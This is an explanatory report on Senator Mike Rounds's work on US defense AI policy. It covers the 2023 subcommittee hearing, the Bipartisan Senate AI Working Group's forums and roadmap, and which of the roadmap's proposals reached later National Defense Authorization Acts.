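# Mike Rounds and defense AI policy: from the Senate AI working group to the annual defense bill

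## What were Rounds's two roles in the Senate?

Mike Rounds is a Republican senator from South Dakota. He was the state's governor from 2003 to 2011, entered the US Senate in January 2015 and won a third term in November 2026. Two positions have let him work on the military's use of artificial intelligence (AI). He sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the yearly defense policy law, and this lets him add text to the bill. He was also one of four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, who chose AI experts to speak to their colleagues in 2023 and early 2024 and then published a list of recommendations. The effect of those choices on law is much harder to trace than that of his committee work.

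### The defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets policy for the US Department of Defense (DOD) and authorizes defense spending. Since 2025, the government has also called the DOD the Department of War. The 794-page NDAA for fiscal year (FY) 2025 was the 64th in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The FY2026 NDAA followed in December 2025.

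Work on the annual defense bill starts around February, when the president sends Congress a budget request. DOD often sends provisions it wants in the law. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees then hold separate hearings. In the Senate, each subcommittee amends a draft from its chair and votes to send it to the full committee. The full committee then amends those drafts, along with one from its own chair on matters that fit no subcommittee, and approves its version of the bill.

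The bill then goes to the Senate floor, where senators from outside the committee can also propose amendments. In practice, the Senate usually has to agree unanimously on which amendments to consider, and it has sometimes considered more than 100. Ending debate can take 60 votes. The House meanwhile passes its own bill, and negotiators, mostly from the two Armed Services Committees, settle the differences. Both chambers vote on the settled text, which can no longer be amended, and it becomes law when the president signs it.

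The Senate committee amends the bill mostly in closed session. Outsiders can compare the committee version with the final law, but they can seldom tell which senator asked for a particular sentence.

The NDAA sets out what DOD may spend money on and recommends amounts, but the money comes from appropriations bills, which a different committee writes. Rounds now sits on the Appropriations Committee as well, though not on its defense subcommittee. The Congressional Research Service considers the NDAA a fairly reliable sign of how Congress will fund particular programs, but a program can be in the NDAA and still get no money. Many provisions need little new money, because they order DOD to write a policy or to tell Congress when it has done something.

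Legislators put AI provisions in the NDAA because Congress means to pass that bill anyway, so a provision only has to stay in it. A free-standing AI bill needs its own committee vote, floor time and majority in each chamber, and one determined opponent can be enough to stop it. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who also belonged to the working group, had a bipartisan bill on the government's AI Safety Institute. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it in 2024, as Axios reported in *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the FY2026 NDAA. They also give older examples of the bill's reach, such as the FY2019 NDAA, which effectively barred the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. That law also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose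 recommendations come up repeatedly below.

Rounds's area in this process is the Cybersecurity Subcommittee, where he has been the top Republican since it began in 2017, according to his office in *Rounds to Chair Armed Services Cybersecurity Subcommittee in 119th Congress*. Democrats held the Senate in 2023 and 2024, so Joe Manchin of West Virginia chaired the subcommittee and prepared its draft. As ranking member, the senior senator of the minority, Rounds could question witnesses, propose amendments and vote in both the subcommittee and the full committee.

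The subcommittee oversees only part of DOD's work on AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *118th Congress subcommittees* page lists its responsibilities as US Cyber Command, the military's chief information officers and the budgets for cyber and information technology research. DOD's main research office and its research agency, DARPA, are under the Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities, on which Rounds did not sit. Neither subcommittee's entry names the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which coordinates DOD's use of AI. The subcommittee therefore gave Rounds a natural basis for work on AI in cyber defense, but he depended on the full committee for the rest of defense AI policy.

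### The hearing of April 19, 2023

The Cybersecurity Subcommittee took up AI well before it had a bill to amend. On April 19, 2023, five of its nine members attended a public hearing on what commercial AI could do for DOD. The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers about 75 minutes and three witnesses.

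Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization with large defense contracts, and had served on the AI commission. He mostly wanted the government to know who was building what. He proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over private industry, to make companies report large computing clusters and large training runs. He said DOD's contracts should require cloud providers to check who their customers are before those customers train large models, and should require AI developers to protect their models from theft. He also asked for strong export controls on advanced chips, research into controls built into the chips, and more intelligence work on foreign AI programs. Under questioning, he went further and called for large models to be licensed.

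Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, wanted DOD to buy commercial AI, give it to soldiers early, and improve it as they used it. He said that nobody could run a cutting-edge language model on DOD's secret networks at the time, and that a tenth of a percent of the department's budget would fix that. He wanted at least 5 percent of the budget to go to capabilities that would terrify adversaries.

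Josh Lospinoso, chief executive of the security company Shift5, said that most major weapons could not support AI because most of the data they generate is lost before anyone collects it. He said some contractors restrict access to the rest so they can sell more products that use it. He asked for funding and formal requirements to fix this in both old and new weapons, and for DOD to own the data. Sankar and Lospinoso may have been right, but they had a commercial interest in their advice because their companies sell the sort of thing they recommended.

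Rounds's opening statement focused on the subcommittee's subject. DOD's 2018 AI strategy had predicted that AI would change the battlefield, and "that future battlefield is here," he said. He described AI tools that spot anomalies on military networks and patch weaknesses faster than people can, but warned that AI systems also give attackers a new target. He asked the witnesses how Congress should balance the demand for more research against calls to stop.

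One of those calls, an open letter from the month before, had asked AI developers to halt work on their most powerful systems for six months. Rounds returned to the idea in his first questions. He asked whether anyone could expect other countries to stop, and what would happen if the United States slowed down while Congress worked on policy. His own view was that "the greater risk is taking a pause" while rivals leap ahead, because AI would decide all future competition between great powers.

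Matheny thought a verifiable international pause was "close to impossible" and was unsure what anyone would do with the time. Sankar asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days," apart from a lost lead. Lospinoso said a pause would cost the United States its influence over norms and ethics as well as its technical position. None of the three had come to argue for a pause, so their agreement is weak evidence against one. Matheny came closest to making the case for it when he told another senator, Eric Schmitt, that the best argument for a pause was that American labs needed to secure their models against theft. All three also wanted some regulation. Rounds did not say which of their rules, if any, he would support.

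He also asked the witnesses a leading question about whether dozens of countries had already deployed weapons with some degree of AI. As an example, he said that loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to hit) had chosen targets without a human order in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. He offered no source, and the witnesses agreed without adding evidence.

Two later exchanges went beyond the military. Rounds had read the AI commission's classified report and thought parts of it could help with health care and other civilian matters. But the chairs of other Senate committees often could not see it, which he found "extremely concerning." Matheny offered to ask about a less classified version. When Matheny argued for letting more foreign scientists stay in the country, Rounds agreed and asked the room to imagine what would have happened if America had turned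 Albert Einstein away.

### The working group

The underlying issue in the complaint about the classified report was how the Senate divides its work. AI affects health, banking, elections, labor and war, which are each handled by a different committee. The working group took this as its starting point.

Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, formed the group. By mid-May 2023 he had commitments from Rounds, Young and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, as Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. On June 6 Schumer (2023) and the other three wrote to their colleagues to announce three senators-only briefings. The first would cover the current state of AI, the second where it was heading and how America could stay ahead, and the third how DOD and the intelligence agencies were using it.

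The classified session on national security, planned as the last of the three, came second, on July 11, with about 70 senators present, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says*. The briefers included Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks and Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence. A third session, on the future of AI, followed later that month, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer's third briefing on AI* (2023). The group's own later account describes the briefings as "culminating" in the classified one, which reflects the planned order rather than the actual one. Whether or not anyone meant it as an answer to Rounds, the classified session gave every senator who attended, whatever their committee, a classified briefing on AI.

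In the fall the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held nine closed-door meetings, which it called AI Insight Forums. Each had a theme, such as the workforce, elections or privacy, and the last covered national security. The group invited all senators and their staff. Its own senators moderated and left much of the debate to the guests, more than 150 people over the series from companies, universities, unions and civil rights groups. In its May 2024 report, the roadmap, the group defended the format as a way to get "unvarnished" discussion among people who rarely meet.

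Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the AI working group's decision to meet in private a consequential mistake, and they had objected to Schumer about it in June 2023. The group partly met this objection by publishing the names of those who attended and links to their written statements. It did not publish what the guests said to each other or how the senators responded, which makes influence hard to trace. The Armed Services Committee creates the same difficulty by amending the NDAA in private.

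The working group was not a committee, so it had no jurisdiction over bills and could not amend them or send them to the floor. Schumer told senators in July 2023 that committees would remain "the key drivers," and the roadmap mostly encourages "the relevant committees" to consider proposals. A recommendation on defense therefore needed a member of the Armed Services Committee to take it up.

In 2023 and 2024 Rounds was the only one of the working group's four members on the Senate Armed Services Committee. The subcommittee lists in the committee's *Reed, Wicker Announce SASC Subcommittee Assignments for 118th Congress* include Rounds three times but not Schumer, Heinrich or Young. Heinrich had served on the committee but left before 2023. In 2019 and 2020 he was the top Democrat on the subcommittee for nuclear forces and sat on the Cybersecurity Subcommittee, which Rounds chaired, as the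 committee's *Inhofe, Reed Announce Subcommittee Leadership, Membership* records. Only Rounds could vote on the committee's version of the bill, though the other three could file floor amendments and Schumer, as majority leader, had great influence over when the bill reached the floor.

Rounds opened the first forum with Schumer on September 13, 2023, before an audience that included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the union leader Elizabeth Shuler. His prepared text, quoted in *Here's what GOP Sen. Mike Rounds told Musk, Zuckerberg, other experts* (Elkind, 2023), partly resembled his remarks in April. He said AI would be "one of the main tools of the modern warfighter," so America had to lead, and he cited Einstein again, this time as a reason the country had managed to build an atomic bomb. He was more guarded on regulation, saying that how, when and in what role Congress should act was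 "a matter of debate" and warning against simple solutions to complex problems. In April he had pressed a view on witnesses who shared it, but as a host whose guests disagreed with each other, he left the question open.

### After January 2025

When Republicans took over the Senate in January 2025, Rounds again became chairman of the Cybersecurity Subcommittee. This gave him Manchin's former job of preparing the draft the subcommittee works from, and by June 2026 he was claiming several wins in the committee version of the FY2027 NDAA. In November 2026 he also used the position to join Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, in pressing the White House to defend better against AI-enabled cyberattacks and to regulate autonomous agents, as Cirrone reported in *US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats, senators warn Trump* (2026).

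Rounds's chairmanship is about to end because Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, 2026), and the majority party supplies the chairs. He will probably become ranking member again in January 2027, unless the committee reshuffles its Republicans.

It is unclear whether the working group still exists. Its members do not seem to have announced any meeting since 2024, or an end to the group. Democrats who want the Senate to move faster on AI have been proposing new bodies instead. Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, suggested a select committee with its own power and resources in a letter that never mentions the working group. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, wants a joint committee with the House. The group therefore looks dormant, though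 its four senators could start meeting again.

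## How did defense priorities enter the Senate AI roadmap?

The working group made its first defense proposals before it held any forums. On July 27, 2023, seven weeks before the first forum, the Senate passed its version of the FY2024 NDAA by 86 votes to 11, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA*. The bill included four AI provisions from Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young in its manager's package, a bundle of amendments that the bill's managers in both parties agree to pass together. The package contained 51 amendments, 21 from each party and nine bipartisan, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2023).

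### The July 2023 provisions

In October Rounds reintroduced all four provisions as a standalone bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023), with the other three senators as cosponsors.

The first provision was for a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find and report flaws in a system. It gave the CDAO 180 days to design one for the "foundational" AI models (general-purpose generative models like those behind chatbots) that DOD was building into its operations. The CDAO had to design the program only if money was available, did not have to run it, and could let DOD adopt models that had not gone through it.

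The second, more ambitious provision gave the CDAO a year to study weaknesses in military AI. The study had to examine what research DOD needed to make its AI systems explainable, and whether the department could detect new behavior when several systems interact or when systems gain more freedom to act. It also had to cover how reliably AI-assisted decision tools would work in combat, and whether people could trace how the tools reached their answers.

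The third called for the secretary of defense to report on the reasons parts of DOD fail to share data with each other, including "cultural barriers," and to provide a plan to fix this so that military AI would have data to use. The fourth, which did not concern DOD, required the Federal Reserve and four other financial regulators to report within 90 days on gaps in their knowledge of AI, how the firms they regulate were using it, and whether they needed new powers.

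The president signed the final law, Public Law 118-31, on December 22, 2023. Its AI subtitle, U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023), contains the bug bounty almost word for word as Section 1542. The study became Section 1545, which makes the secretary of defense responsible instead of the CDAO and omits a part of the October version about whether decision tools could follow DOD's own ethical principles for AI.

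The other two provisions are not in the AI subtitle. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2023) does not include them among the key AI provisions either, but its list is not exhaustive, so the data-sharing report may be elsewhere in the law. The financial report was almost certainly dropped, because a 2024 amendment on Rounds's website, the U.S. Senate's *Increasing AI Transparency in Financial Services Act*, would have added the same report to the FY2025 bill.

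The bug bounty and the study are good evidence that the four senators could get defense AI provisions into law together. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared the two chambers' bills in its *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker* and found both provisions only in the Senate's. Akin Gump lists the bug bounty in both bills, perhaps because the Senate also passed its text under the House's bill number. A senator from South Dakota and one from New Mexico, presumably Rounds and Heinrich, had also introduced the bug bounty as a separate bill on July 26, according to Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023* (2023).

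The same law contained AI provisions outside the package. Section 1544 gave DOD 120 days to plan how it would use generative AI and to clarify when people must oversee AI that helps plan lethal operations. DOD also had to find commercial language models and make them available on classified networks, where appropriate. At the April 2023 hearing, Sankar had complained about the lack of such models. Section 1521 set up a council to oversee how the CDAO manages data and AI. Manchin and Rounds, who led the Cybersecurity Subcommittee, had introduced a bill for such a council on October 3, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee (U.S. Senate, 2023). Defense AI legislation was therefore already moving through the committee, with Rounds involved, before the working group held a forum on the subject.

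### The ninth forum

The working group held its forum on national security on December 6, 2023. House and Senate negotiators filed the final text of the FY2024 NDAA that same day, so the forum came too late to affect that bill. It could only have influenced the roadmap or later bills.

The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 guests. About half came from business, including the heads of Palantir, Anduril, Scale AI, Shield AI and Booz Allen Hamilton, and the president of the aerospace trade association. Eight were former officials, military officers or policy researchers. Two, Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey, worked for civil liberties organizations, and one led a union. Schumer moderated the first part, on innovation and competition with China, and Rounds, Young and Heinrich each moderated a later part. The public record does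 not show what Rounds asked.

The written statements show what some guests wanted. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, had led Project Maven, DOD's early effort to put AI into use, and the Joint AI Center, a forerunner of the CDAO. His main complaint in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (Shanahan, 2023) was that DOD runs successful AI pilot projects and then struggles to expand them. He thought DOD was too averse to risk, and he wanted "bigger AI bets" and a substantial increase in funding. He also wanted new weapons programs to include AI requirements from the start, because adding AI to old systems works less well.

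He also wanted AI systems tested at every stage of their life and saw no conflict between testing and speed. He called for talks with China because both countries could field unsafe systems if they overestimated each other's progress. He rejected the idea that America had already lost an AI race, since China's military had similar trouble expanding its projects.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had chaired the AI commission. In his statement, *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, he warned that the US military could lose its technical advantage within a decade unless it adopted AI faster. On trips to Ukraine he had seen technology, including AI, make a difference on the battlefield, and he argued that a $5,000 drone can easily destroy a $5 million tank. He repeated the commission's request for $32 billion for non-defense AI research. He also mentioned that he had invested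 in many AI companies, which gave him a financial interest in the subject.

But he also asked for limits, including capability thresholds at which developers would "stop and consider how to handle this new capability." He doubted that governments would agree to restrict robotic warfare, but thought they could probably agree to require meaningful human control.

Patel, of the Brennan Center for Justice, argued in her *AI Insight Forum* statement (Patel, 2023) that the government was writing rules for its own use of AI and then exempting national security from them. A 2022 law on AI in government left out the intelligence agencies entirely and excused DOD from listing its uses of AI. President Biden's October 2023 executive order kept those exemptions and added a broad one for national security systems.

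Most of Patel's examples concerned domestic security agencies. The FBI, for instance, had tested how often its facial recognition system found a person who was in its database, but not how often it matched the wrong person. The FBI reasoned that the system only produced leads, so a wrong match did not count as an error. Patel wanted Congress to apply the government's AI safeguards to national security systems, create independent oversight of their effects on privacy and civil liberties, and give people a way to challenge decisions based on those systems.

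In *Statement of Patrick Toomey* (Toomey, 2023), Toomey, of the American Civil Liberties Union, also objected to weaker protections for national security AI. Brandon Tseng, the president of the drone company Shield AI, asked for nearly the opposite in *U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum on National Security* (Tseng, 2023), suggesting that Congress include "appropriate regulatory waivers" for AI used in national security.

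In his closing remarks, Schumer announced three points of consensus (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*): that America's lead in AI can strengthen its national security, that keeping this lead requires "robust investments" in the defense AI industry, and that any effort on AI for national security must take account of competition with China. None of the points covers civil liberties, testing or talks with China.

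The announcement is weak evidence of what the discussion achieved. Before any guest had spoken, Schumer had made the first and third points in nearly the same words in his prepared welcome, *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* (Schumer, 2023). The call for more money was new and was welcome to many people in the room. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told reporters afterwards that AI should get one percent of the Pentagon's budget. But Patel had not asked for more defense spending in her statement, and without a transcript it is impossible to tell whether she agreed to it or just did not object.

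### "Pride of ownership"

Rounds also told reporters that day that the group had "five or six" bills in mind, but he would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*. He said committees would be less willing to take up the ideas if the four senators claimed "pride of ownership up front." He preferred to hand the ideas to the committees to develop, after which, he said, "we can grin and say we had a part in that."

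This approach made sense for a group with no power over committees. It also makes Rounds's influence harder to check, because he planned to leave his name off ideas at first and claim some of the credit later.

The reporters also asked about the FY2024 NDAA, whose final text was due that night. Rounds said its AI provisions were "not going to be enough" and that Congress would have to make AI part of its focus every year. He was not worried that the European Union was about to finish its AI Act first. If Europe treated the law as a way to regulate, he said, it would "chase AI development to the United States." He had made a similar argument in April, when he said that slowing down was the bigger danger.

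### The roadmap's defense recommendations

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its roadmap on May 15, 2024. The roadmap's defense material is mainly in the chapters on innovation and national security.

The innovation chapter is about money. It asks Congress to reach at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI as soon as possible, which is the AI commission's figure, and to use emergency appropriations to close the gap in the meantime. It also supports money for defense AI in any such emergency bill, "commensurate with the requirements needed" to address threats and opportunities, but names no sum. It then lists twelve defense priorities, which fall into five groups:

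- Weapons of mass destruction: test facilities and model evaluation tools at the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse, and AI-assisted chemical and biological synthesis with safeguards against dangerous products.
- Combat: secure and trustworthy algorithms for autonomous platforms, a network linking sensors and commanders across the services and allies (Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control), and tools that help troops learn from and improve how their weapons operate.
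- Data and computing: ways to move sensor and other data between programs, including highly secret ones, and more supercomputers and AI staff inside DOD.
- Administration: AI tools for applying federal purchasing rules, and for logistics and predicting when weapons need maintenance.
- Research and allies: more money for DARPA's AI work, and joint development with Australia and the United Kingdom under the AUKUS security pact.

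The National Security chapter covers cyber operations, the area Rounds knew best, in a single sentence encouraging a bill to bolster the use of AI in US cyber capabilities. It says more about personnel, recommending that DOD and the intelligence agencies build the AI career paths and training set out in the FY2020 NDAA, and that the military bring in experienced specialists at senior levels. It also recommends that committees keep pressing the executive branch to process security clearances quickly for people with AI skills.

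The chapter is cautious about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It praises DOD for being open about its policy on these weapons and recommends that committees assess whether to write parts of that policy into law or require something else, such as telling Congress when DOD develops or deploys them. The House's FY2024 bill already included a related requirement to notify Congress of changes to DOD's policy.

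The working group admits that experts do not agree on how to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks, or on how to tell when someone has built it. It asks committees to work with experts on a better definition, estimate how likely AGI is and how large its risks would be, and base policy on that analysis. It also wants intelligence agencies to keep monitoring adversaries' work on AI, including AGI.

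Several recommendations aim to keep powerful AI from adversaries. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips, and the roadmap recommends examining whether it needs new powers, including over security mechanisms built into the chips. The roadmap also calls for a framework for deciding "when, or if," to control exports of powerful AI systems.

The roadmap also calls for a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's possession that the government should treat it as classified. The framework would follow the approach used for Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, which is classified from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. Applying that approach to AI could put a private company's model under government secrecy rules. The roadmap does not specify where the threshold should be or what would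 happen to the company.

The working group also asked agencies to work with AI developers to keep models from leaking or reconstructing classified information, and asked committees to consider how to stop adversaries from obtaining what they would need for AI-enhanced bioweapons. The rest of the chapter covers subjects further from defense, including space debris, AI's energy demand, fentanyl trafficking and digital trade.

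### How much of this came from Rounds?

Some of the roadmap matches what Rounds had said in committee. In April 2023 he described AI tools for cyber defense and agreed that the country should admit more foreign scientists. The roadmap supports AI in cyber operations, and its workforce chapter encourages legislation on high-skilled immigration "in support of national security." He opposed a pause in AI development, and the roadmap does not propose one. Its request for ways to store and share sensor data also resembles the data-sharing report the four senators sought in 2023.

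Other parts of the roadmap are closer to what the April witnesses said. Matheny had asked for strong export controls and research into controls on chips, and Lospinoso had complained that weapons lose most of their data. Rounds had heard both, so he could easily have brought these ideas to the working group. But the group cites the AI commission for its spending target and for advice on bioweapons, and any member of the group could have read the commission's public report. Classifying AI models and defining AGI were not prominent in Rounds's April remarks.

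The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote the roadmap as "we" and did not say who drafted which part. The file name of Schumer's copy includes "confidential" and "514 edits 110pm," which suggests that an unnamed person was still editing on May 14, the day before publication. Rounds likely contributed to the defense recommendations, but establishing his role would require earlier drafts or accounts from staff.

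Rounds's influence is easier to see on banking. The roadmap explicitly supports Section 3 of S. 3050, a bill he introduced in October 2023. That section calls for a report on AI from financial regulators.

### Did the roadmap neglect civil rights?

One objection to the roadmap is that it put military and industry spending ahead of civil rights. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, whose president had taken part in the forum on privacy, credited the forums with educating policymakers but said the roadmap "de-emphasizes or is silent on key public interest values."

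The roadmap supports this because it is more detailed on research funding and defense than on bias. It sets a spending target for research and lists twelve defense priorities, while on bias it acknowledges that "some have concerns" and encourages committees to explore how AI affects different groups, "both positively and negatively." The National Security chapter does not include Patel's proposals for safeguards or independent oversight. The working group's summary of the ninth forum also omits the civil liberties arguments and reports agreement that the country needs to invest and stay ahead of its adversaries.

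The objection is weaker on funding, because the $32 billion would fund non-defense work, including research on privacy, transparency and explainability. The roadmap also supports a comprehensive federal privacy law, which Patel had asked for. But she wanted the law to cover the government's own purchase and use of personal data, which the roadmap does not mention.

The roadmap partly answers its critics. The working group wrote that its recommendations were "not an exhaustive menu" and covered areas where it had found consensus. It also said that existing civil rights and consumer protection laws must apply consistently to AI, that committees should fill any gaps, and that opaque systems may be unacceptable where the law requires people to understand how a decision was made.

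This is a reasonable answer for a bank or an employer that uses AI, because discrimination law already applies to them. It does much less to address Patel's complaint that the government's AI rules exempt national security agencies, because applying those rules more consistently would leave the exemptions in place.

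## Which proposals for using AI in defense reached the NDAA?

In July 2024, two months after the working group published its roadmap, Rounds told Axios, "I don't see a megabill coming in on AI." He expected changes "on a committee-by-committee basis" and said the NDAA was already full of AI provisions.

The Senate passed the FY2025 NDAA by 85 votes to 14 in December 2024. Negotiators left many free-standing AI bills out of it, according to National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025). One was the CREATE AI Act, a plan for shared national AI research resources that the Senate AI working group's roadmap had endorsed by name.

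The AI provisions that survived mostly tell defense agencies to start pilot programs and do little to regulate AI, as Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2024) observed in *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*. They contrasted this with the working group's call for comprehensive AI legislation. The contrast is a little unfair, because the group had mostly asked committees to consider proposals one at a time, and a pilot program could largely meet some of its defense proposals.

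The table below pairs the roadmap's proposals for expanding DOD's use of AI with provisions on the same subject in the three NDAAs since. The FY2025 provisions come mainly from a list by ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI laws. The FY2026 provisions come from the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026). Most of the credits to Rounds come from his press releases, so a blank does not mean he had no part in a provision.

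| Roadmap recommendation | Matching provision | Status | Who is credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better workflows in the defense industry | AI pilot at DOD depots, shipyards and factories (FY2025, Section 237) | Final law | Rounds, as "led" |
| AI tools for applying purchasing rules | The same pilot's work on contracts (FY2025, Section 237) | Final law | Rounds, as "led" |
| AI for logistics | Two pilots of commercial AI (FY2026, Section 347) | Final law | Rounds, as "supported" |
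| Predictive maintenance | Pilots for ground vehicles (FY2026, Section 350) | Final law | Not on Rounds's lists |
| More AI in cyber operations | Cyber Command plan for working with industry (FY2026) | Final, according to Rounds; section not identified | Rounds, among his own "victories" |
| More computing and AI capacity inside DOD | Computing program (FY2025, Section 1532); task force on AI test environments (FY2026, Section 1534) | Final law | Rounds, as "supported," for the task force only |
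| Tools to learn from how weapons perform | Study of a center for AI-enabled weapons (FY2025, Section 1534) | Final law | Schumer |
| Joint AI development with allies | Working group with allies and partners (FY2025, Section 1087) | Final law | Not on Rounds's lists |
| AI career paths and training | Official for the AI workforce; AI courses (FY2025, Sections 221 and 222) | Final law | Not on Rounds's lists |
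| Faster buying of AI that has passed tests | Lighter security paperwork (FY2027) | Committee version | Rounds, among his own "victories" |
| Fast security clearances for AI specialists | None found | None | None |

Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* credits Schumer with an amendment to establish the weapons center. The final law only requires DOD to evaluate whether a center would be feasible.

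### The pilot for shipyards and contracts

Section 237 gave DOD 60 days to start testing whether AI software can improve "workflow and operations" in the depots, shipyards and factories that DOD runs itself, and in the administration of its contracts. The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 237*, lets the department create a new program or designate an existing one. DOD must use "best in breed" software and connect that software to authoritative sources of data.

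A year after the pilot starts, DOD must send the House and Senate Armed Services Committees a report that evaluates each software platform, describes how the work changed and measures the effect at each site. U.S. Congress' *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* (2024) became law on December 23, 2024, which gave DOD until February 21, 2025, to start the pilot. The report would therefore be due by about February 2026. Section 237 does not require DOD to publish the report.

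The work at depots and shipyards under Section 237 fits the roadmap's logistics item fairly well. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group had asked for AI to help with logistics, "such as improving workflows across the defense industrial base," and to predict when weapons need maintenance. Section 237 does not mention predictive maintenance and covers only facilities that DOD runs, whereas the defense industrial base consists largely of private companies.

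Congress came closer to the rest of that item a year later. Section 350 of the FY2026 NDAA gave the Army, Navy and Air Force 90 days to launch pilot programs using commercial AI to improve ground vehicle maintenance. Section 347 requires two pilot programs using commercial AI in logistics and gives priority to small companies and those new to defense work.

The pilot matches the roadmap's item on purchasing rules less closely. Contract administration is only part of applying those rules, and mostly happens after the government has chosen a supplier. The pilot covers the review and adjudication of contracts and a modernization project at the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors for DOD. Software for those jobs might well help staff apply the rules, but Section 237 does not specifically require that.

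The Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Secures South Dakota Victories in FY25 NDAA* describes this part of the pilot as a program to help the agency "process small business contracts." Section 237 never mentions small businesses. Small businesses would benefit if the software sped up contracts in general, which may have been the aim, but DOD could comply by using it only on contracts with large companies. The office also presents the shipyard work and the contract work as two programs, though the law requires only one.

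Rounds still has a good claim to the provision. On July 24, 2024, he introduced a bill with nearly the same text, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4758* (2024), which had no cosponsors. The NDAA language probably did not come from that bill, because the Armed Services Committee had reported its version of the NDAA 16 days earlier. That version, the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), already had a section headed "Pilot programs on use of artificial intelligence."

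*Rounds Introduces Artificial Intelligence Policy Package*, from Rounds's office, describes the bill as already part of the Senate's NDAA text. Most likely, Rounds got the language into the committee version first and then introduced it separately, which publicly attached his name to it. In December 2023 he had talked about doing the reverse and leaving the working group's names off its ideas at first.

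The most direct link between the pilot and the working group is in the same announcement, where Rounds said that after the Insight Forums, "we have been looking at ways to promote the safe, responsible use" of AI. But he was talking about a package of five bills, four of them on civilian subjects, and did not say that the pilot bill came out of a forum.

His bill would have required DOD to spend at least $35 million on the pilot. The final law sets no minimum and adds the option of designating an existing program, so DOD could comply without spending much new money. The working group had listed both the logistics and the procurement items as priorities for emergency funding, so the final law falls well short of the roadmap on funding.

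### Cyber Command and AI sandboxes in FY2026

GovWin found nearly three times as many AI measures in the FY2026 NDAA as in the previous one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, the House passed the final text 312 to 112 on December 10, 2025, the Senate passed it 77 to 20 a week later, and it became law on December 18.

Rounds took credit for a provision that matches the roadmap's one-sentence request on AI in cyber operations. The committee version required the head of Cyber Command, the military's cyber operations command, to plan how to work with companies and universities on AI-enabled cyber tools, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Secures National Defense Victories*. The commander would write the plan with senior DOD officials for AI and research.

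*Rounds Secures South Dakota Wins in Final NDAA*, a release from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds on the final law, gives more detail. Cyber Command has to identify new joint research with industry, set milestones, and work out how to move tools from development into operations. It also has to assess what infrastructure it needs and whether its organization suits the work, and then brief Congress. This description mentions only industry. Negotiators may have removed universities from the provision, or the office may have left them out of its summary.

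It is also unclear where the plan appears in the final law. The Congressional Research Service's summary lists no section for it, but covers only selected provisions. GovWin's list for contractors omits it too. Negotiators may have moved it to the explanatory statement, which accompanies the bill and gives DOD instructions but is not part of the statute. Rounds's description is too specific to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence than a numbered section.

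The idea that Cyber Command should plan for AI predates the working group. Congress ordered a similar plan, DOD's "roadmap and implementation plan for cyber adoption of AI," in the FY2023 NDAA, which became law in December 2022. Section 1542 of the FY2026 NDAA requires an annual review of whether the command's AI investments fit the milestones in that earlier plan. The FY2026 plan may add useful detail on outside partners.

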